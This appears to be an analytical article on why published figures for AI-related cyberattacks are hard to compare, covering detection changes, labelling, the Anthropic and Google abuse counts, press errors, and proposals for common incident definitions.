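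Stronger enforcement can make other counts fall. Google now uses defences that detect extraction attempts in real time and make the copied answers less useful for training. If a provider cuts off a campaign after 1,000 prompts instead of 100,000, it counts 99% fewer extraction prompts from that campaign, even though just as many companies tried to copy the model. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch routes when one is blocked. Blocking requests at one provider could therefore raise the count at another.

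#### The rise in risk scores

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is too large to be chance. If about half of the 832 accounts fall in each period, the 22.6-point difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The scoring could also explain some of the rise. Up to 35 of the 100 possible points depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and programming connections score highest for interface risk. An attacker who made the same requests through a newer model or a coding agent might therefore get a higher score. But Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between attackers who used only the chat window and those who used only coding agents, so a change of interface probably isn't the main cause.

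They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the scores. From the first half of the year to the second, activity that involved finding accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. This suggests that more attackers were using Claude during break-ins and not just to prepare for them. The evidence is reasonable for the accounts that Anthropic catches but weaker for attackers in general. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they give only a total for the whole year.

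Next year's figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic has used the study to update its detection systems to catch more of the highest-risk users, so the share of high-risk accounts among those it bans should rise even if attackers behave the same way. It has also begun blocking some prohibited requests immediately on its most capable models, which could leave fewer long conversations to analyse.

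#### Prices and random samples

The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites Google's finding that marketplace prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, along with growing demand. Criminals set these prices, but providers affect them too. If providers shut down stolen accounts faster, fewer remain for sale and the price rises, even if no more criminals want them.

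A provider could measure abuse better by checking a random sample of all its accounts each year with the same detection rules. If one account in 10,000 were abusive, a sample of a million would contain about 100. A rise to 150 the next year would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The provider would still miss abuse that its rules can't recognise, but improvements in its everyday enforcement would no longer look like growth in attacks. It would have to scan the conversations of many innocent customers, although it could do this automatically and publish only the totals.

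## Comparing the figures across years and sources

Press articles often cite growth rates from intrusion records, surveys, decoys and flaw counts in the same paragraph. The table lists the best-known of these figures. "Target" marks figures for attacks on AI systems, and "tool" marks figures for attacks that use AI. The base of a growth rate is the earlier count.

| Figure | Target or tool | Unit | Base | Period | Observed group | Change of method |
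|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, up 89% | Tool | Attacks by "AI-enabled" groups | 2024 count, unpublished | 2024 to 2025 | Its customers | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike, over 90 | Target and tool | Organisations | None | August 2025 | Its customers | No earlier figure |
| CrowdStrike, up 4% | Neither (all intrusions) | Intrusions | Previous year's count | Year to June 2026 | Its customers | Yes, added automated attacks |
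| IBM, 13% to 21% | Target | Organisations | About 600 breached organisations | Years to February 2025 and February 2026 | Breached organisations | Possibly, in wording and listed causes |
| IBM, 16% to 25% | Tool | Breaches | Malicious breaches in 2026, unclear in 2025 | Same as above | Breached organisations | Possibly, in the base |
| HiddenLayer, 67% to 74% | Target | Organisations | Probably 150, then 250 respondents | About 2023, then 2024 | IT and data science leaders | Possibly, in the answer options |
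| Sysdig, tenfold | Target | Model requests | Earlier count, not given | July 2024 | Cloud accounts it monitors | Unknown |
| GreyNoise, 91,403 | Target, but mostly test questions | Sessions | None | October 2025 to January 2026 | Its decoy servers | No earlier figure |
| Guru and colleagues, 33.5% to 56.1% | Tool | Accounts rated medium risk or higher | Banned accounts studied | Two halves of one year, 2025–26 | Claude users that Anthropic caught | Possibly, in detection |
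| Verizon, 20% to 31% | Neither | Breaches that began with a software flaw | All breaches | Years to October 2024 and October 2025 | Cases from many contributors | Yes, in a neighbouring category |
| Kaspersky, tenfold | Neither | Recorded flaws in AI software | About 94 | Late 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | Public lists of flaws | Unknown |
| Girnus and colleagues, up 34.6% | Neither | Recorded flaws in AI systems | About 1,580 | 2024 to 2025 | The CVE list | Unknown |
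| Censys, up 63% | Neither | Internet addresses | 164,088 | October 2025 to July 2026 | Servers open to the internet | Possibly, in the product list |
| Kaspersky, almost fivefold | Neither | Detections of fake AI apps | Early 2025 count | January to April, 2025 and 2026 | Small and medium-sized customers | Unknown |

No two rows share the same unit, base and period, so an average of the percentages would be meaningless. Only the IBM (13% to 21%), HiddenLayer and Sysdig rows give a growth rate for attacks on AI systems. Two of the three largest increases in the table are in software flaws and fake apps, not attacks on AI systems.

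### What makes a count rise

A published count of attacks on AI systems is the product of four things:

observed attacks = exposed systems × attacks per system × chance of detection × chance of being labelled an attack on AI

The rate that matters to someone who owns an AI system is the number of attacks per system. The chance that a source detects an attack depends on where its sensors are and how good they are, and the chance that it labels the attack as one on AI depends on how it defines the term.

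The four terms multiply, so modest changes in each can produce a large change in the total. In this invented example, exposure grows by a factor of 1.63, as in the Censys figures, while attackers hit each system as often as before.

| | Year one | Year two | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | 100,000 | 163,000 | 1.63 |
| Attacks per system | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
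| Chance of being labelled an attack on AI | 50% | 65% | 1.3 |
| **Published count** | **500** | **1,271** | **2.54** |

The published count rises by 154%, while the true number of attacks rises from 10,000 to 16,300. That increase is a problem for the police or an insurer, but the owner of any one system is in no more danger than before. Even if exposure hadn't grown, better detection and looser labelling would have raised the count by 56%.

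A count can also stay flat while attacks increase, for example if attacks per system double but attackers move to places where the source detects half as large a share of them.

The formula is only a rough guide because it works with averages. Newly exposed systems may be easier to break into than old ones, and LLMjacking can hit a company that wasn't running any AI. The formula still helps identify which of its four terms a source has measured, though sources usually don't measure any of them separately.

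#### How far labelling can move a total

Changes in labelling can suddenly change a total. Cisco Talos (2026), the research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, finds AI-related software flaws by searching for keywords. Adding "openclaw" to its keyword list brought in another 536 flaws. The author calls such counts "sensitive to keyword drift" and is considering whether to stop publishing this one.

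*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger error when it reported that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two at Safe Security, a security company. They collected 2,811 ransomware events from 2023 and 2024, of which 2,272 were by eight groups that they considered AI-enabled. The 80% includes every event by those groups, whether or not anyone had found that AI was used in it.

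One group, LockBit, accounted for 815 events. If the paper had not labelled LockBit as using AI, the share would have been 52%. The paper's source for LockBit is a CISA advisory, but Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mention AI. MIT took the paper offline on 31 October 2025.

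### Recurring traps

A 500% rise in attacks can mean a rise from 2 to 12 or from 2,000 to 12,000. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 industry reports on DDoS attacks, which flood a server or network with traffic until it stops responding. It found that reports mix absolute and relative numbers to suit the message, and that a 500% rise may be a small change in absolute terms. This is especially likely with new kinds of attack, because they start near zero. In August 2026, for example, CrowdStrike announced that monthly attempts at device code phishing, which tricks people into approving an attacker's login, had risen fifteenfold in six months, but its press release doesn't give the starting number.

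A share can rise even when the number of attacks falls. IBM's "56% increase", for example, is a rise in share from 16% to 25%. A share can also change because the publisher redraws the categories. Verizon reported that stolen credentials fell to 13% of the ways attackers first get in, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the decline came from Verizon starting to count pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker uses an invented story to win someone's trust. That change doesn't explain why the share for software flaws rose from 20% to 31%, but it widens the gap between the two shares.

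Reports dated the same year often cover different months. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025. IBM's 2026 report and both of CrowdStrike's also include July to October 2025. A burst of attacks in those months, such as the Nx malware in August, could raise the figures in all four reports, and readers could mistake the increases for four independent signs of a trend.

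Adding up totals from different companies can count one campaign several times. The Trivy compromise, for example, could be counted more than once because Forcepoint and CrowdStrike attribute it to groups with different names. Companies may also classify the same attack differently. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how malware communicates with its operators, found that some vendors describe attacks as targeted while others class the same attacks as ordinary.

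Sellers also choose which figures to publicise. CrowdStrike's August press release includes the fifteenfold rise in device code phishing, a 171% rise in criminal activity aimed at cloud systems and a doubling of intrusions that began with a fraudulent phone call. It leaves out the 4% rise in intrusions overall, which SiliconANGLE reported. Hiesgen and colleagues found that some DDoS reports also cherry-picked numbers, and that the message became less clear when the data suggested attacks were getting less severe.

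Headlining the kind of attack that rose most can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company tracks 20 kinds of attack, each of which averages 100 cases a year with no trend. Chance alone will make some go up and others down, and the one that rises most will typically show an increase of well over 20%. If the company headlines that increase every year, readers will see constant growth.

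### Can biased figures still show the direction?

Security companies see real intrusions that nobody else sees, so ignoring their figures means ignoring most of the evidence. Even a biased series can show whether attacks are rising, as long as the bias is stable. A company that detects 5% of attacks every year will report far too few, but its growth rate will be right.

DDoS attacks can be used to test both points, because researchers and companies have counted them for years. Hiesgen and colleagues compared ten datasets from 2019 to mid-2023. Some came from companies and others from decoys or "network telescopes", large blocks of unused internet addresses that pick up stray replies from attacks.

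The companies detect attacks that others miss. Netscout, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, compared a sample of its more serious alerts with the academic data and found that the data included only 23% of the targets. For Akamai, the figure was 33%.

The evidence for stable bias is mixed. Four of the five sources that tracked attacks sent directly at a target recorded a rise over the whole period, but Akamai recorded a slight decline. Akamai sees only traffic that customers route through its network, and only customers with their own block of addresses can do that. For attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers, the counts from all five sources rose in 2020 and fell in 2021. But no two sources rose and fell together over the whole period, and in 2023 two decoy networks that use much the same method showed opposite trends.

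Hiesgen and colleagues also compared the victims recorded by each source. Of 28.5 million targets, counted by address and date, only 0.55% appeared in all four academic sources. The main reason is that telescopes and decoys detect different types of attack, and only 1.57% of targets were hit by more than one type. Sources that detect the same type overlap much more. Each of the two decoy networks recorded a little over half of the other's targets, and the attacks that only one of them recorded may help explain why their trends diverged.

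A large change in several independently built series is probably real. A yearly change in one company's figures is much weaker evidence, even about whether the true number rose or fell.

Attacks on AI systems are probably harder to compare across years than DDoS attacks. The basic types of DDoS attack stayed the same throughout the study, but the software that counts as AI changes every few months, and companies are still building tools to detect attacks on it. CrowdStrike changed what it counts as an intrusion in 2026, and Anthropic used its own findings to improve its detection of high-risk users. Most of the figures in the table therefore seem unlikely to meet the condition of stable bias.

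The bias doesn't have to be perfectly stable, though. If a company could show that better detection and broader labelling had together raised its count by no more than half, a rise of 89% would include a real rise of at least 26% (1.89 divided by 1.5). The company could find this limit by running this year's detection rules on last year's stored records. Publishing the number of customers and sensors in each year would also help.

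### Two errors traced to their sources

On 20 May 2026, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN published a story credited to Reuters, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026). It opens with the claim that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials in data breaches. Two days later, ThaiCERT published *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full headline puts such attacks at 31% of recent breaches.

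Verizon's 31% is the share of breaches that began with any exploited software flaw, whether or not AI was involved. The confusion goes back to Verizon's press release of 19 May. One sentence mentions that "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news" and then reports that exploited vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials. Another gives the 31% for vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". A hurried reader could think the 31% counts only breaches involving AI.

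According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's researchers attributed the rise more to organisations falling behind on patching than to AI. The average time to patch a flaw had grown by almost two weeks. The CGTN story quotes Verizon's finding that AI mainly automates techniques defenders already know how to detect, which fits poorly with the story's headline.

The other error is in Security Management's report that the average cost of a data breach had risen to $6 million from $4.99 million a year earlier. Both figures in IBM's press release are for the same year. The average was $6 million for breaches in which attackers used AI and $4.99 million for all breaches.

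IBM's headline probably contributed to the error, because it combines "One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled" with "Costing Companies $6 Million on Average". The true average rose about 12%, from $4.44 million to $4.99 million, while the article implies a rise of 20%. The article's other figures should have raised doubts, because its average costs for breaches of data kept on company premises, in public clouds and in a mixture of places range from $4.56 million to $5.39 million, all well below the supposed overall average.

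In both cases, the publisher mentioned AI alongside a figure in its own announcement, and the press then slightly changed the figure or its label.

### Earlier research on cybercrime statistics

Researchers were criticising cybercrime figures long before language models. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how a few answers can dominate an estimate of losses. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling up to the US population adds $10 billion to the estimate. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey, keeping two rejected answers out of about 5,000 would have tripled the estimate.

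People can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero, so the largest errors push the estimate up rather than cancelling out. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If 2% of people are victims, and half of them answer the survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, victims will make up about 9% of respondents.

This criticism applies most strongly to average costs, such as IBM's figures for particular attacks on AI. Outliers have less effect on a yes-or-no question about whether an organisation had an AI breach, because each respondent counts only once. Uneven response rates and wrong answers can still distort the result. Florêncio and Herley argue that if a kind of attack is rarer than mistaken answers, no sample size will give an accurate estimate.

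*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), a study of mandatory reporting in Britain, cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with biases by company revenue, industry and type of incident. If that share rose to 4%, counts of public reports would increase by a third even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Researchers disagree about whether data breaches are becoming more frequent, even though companies in many places must report them by law. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) lists seven rigorous studies of the question and finds that their conclusions conflict. Most such research relies on three databases whose collection standards are unknown. Attacks on AI systems are probably no easier to measure, since they have a much shorter record and looser definitions.

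The US National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) similarly concludes that no single source can give an exact count of cybercrime as a whole. At least 13 federal agencies help collect the data, and they have no common definition. The panel calls attacks on networks "nondenumerable", meaning there's no obvious way to count them. A ransomware attack on a hospital could count as one offence, one per locked machine, or one per patient who couldn't get treatment.

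### Proposals for common definitions

The panel recommends that police keep their existing crime categories and add a mandatory marker for cybercrime. Police would still record a fraud as fraud, but analysts could pick out the frauds that depended on computers. The same approach would suit AI. A security company could record each intrusion as it does now and add two markers, one for whether the target was an AI system and one for whether the attacker used AI. Analysts could then count each category separately and see which cases belong to both.

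The National Academies also want a clearinghouse that would compare the available sources and set rules for counting crimes with many victims. They suggest studying Verizon's report, which combines data from government and industry, as a model. They acknowledge that police worry new categories will cause spikes in recorded crime. Any new standard for AI attacks would probably cause a similar spike in its first year or two.

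*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly calls for a shared classification of AI security incidents, a dataset that uses it and an organisation through which companies could exchange reports. It also notes that concerns about antitrust law and liability may discourage companies from sharing information.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* argues for separating security incidents from safety incidents. Safety means protecting outsiders from the AI system, while security means protecting the system from outsiders, so a security report needs more detail about the attacker. Separating the two would help because incident databases now mix them. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, in which one company's AI agents attacked another company's AI infrastructure.

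*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database partly addresses this by recording some similar events involving the same systems as "variants" of an existing incident (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). This prevents many near-identical entries, but it could also hide growth if attackers repeat one successful attack thousands of times.

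Even without an agreed definition, security companies could measure how much their records of attacks on AI overlap. Hiesgen and colleagues measured the overlap for DDoS attacks by sending companies a list of targets and asking how many also appeared in their private records, so the companies didn't have to publish their customers' names. For attacks on AI, the list could contain the servers, packages or cloud accounts involved.

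### Checklist for a new figure

- Did the attacker target an AI system, use AI, both or neither?
- What is the unit: attacks, victims, requests, software flaws or something else?
- If it's a percentage, what is it a percentage of, and is that the same in both years?
- If it's a growth rate, what was the starting number?
- Which months does it cover, and do they overlap with those of other figures that seem to confirm it?
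- Did the publisher change its customers, sensors, keywords or definitions between the two counts?
- How much did the number of AI systems grow over the same period?
- Does the full report give the figure in the same words as the press release, and which figures did the press release leave out?
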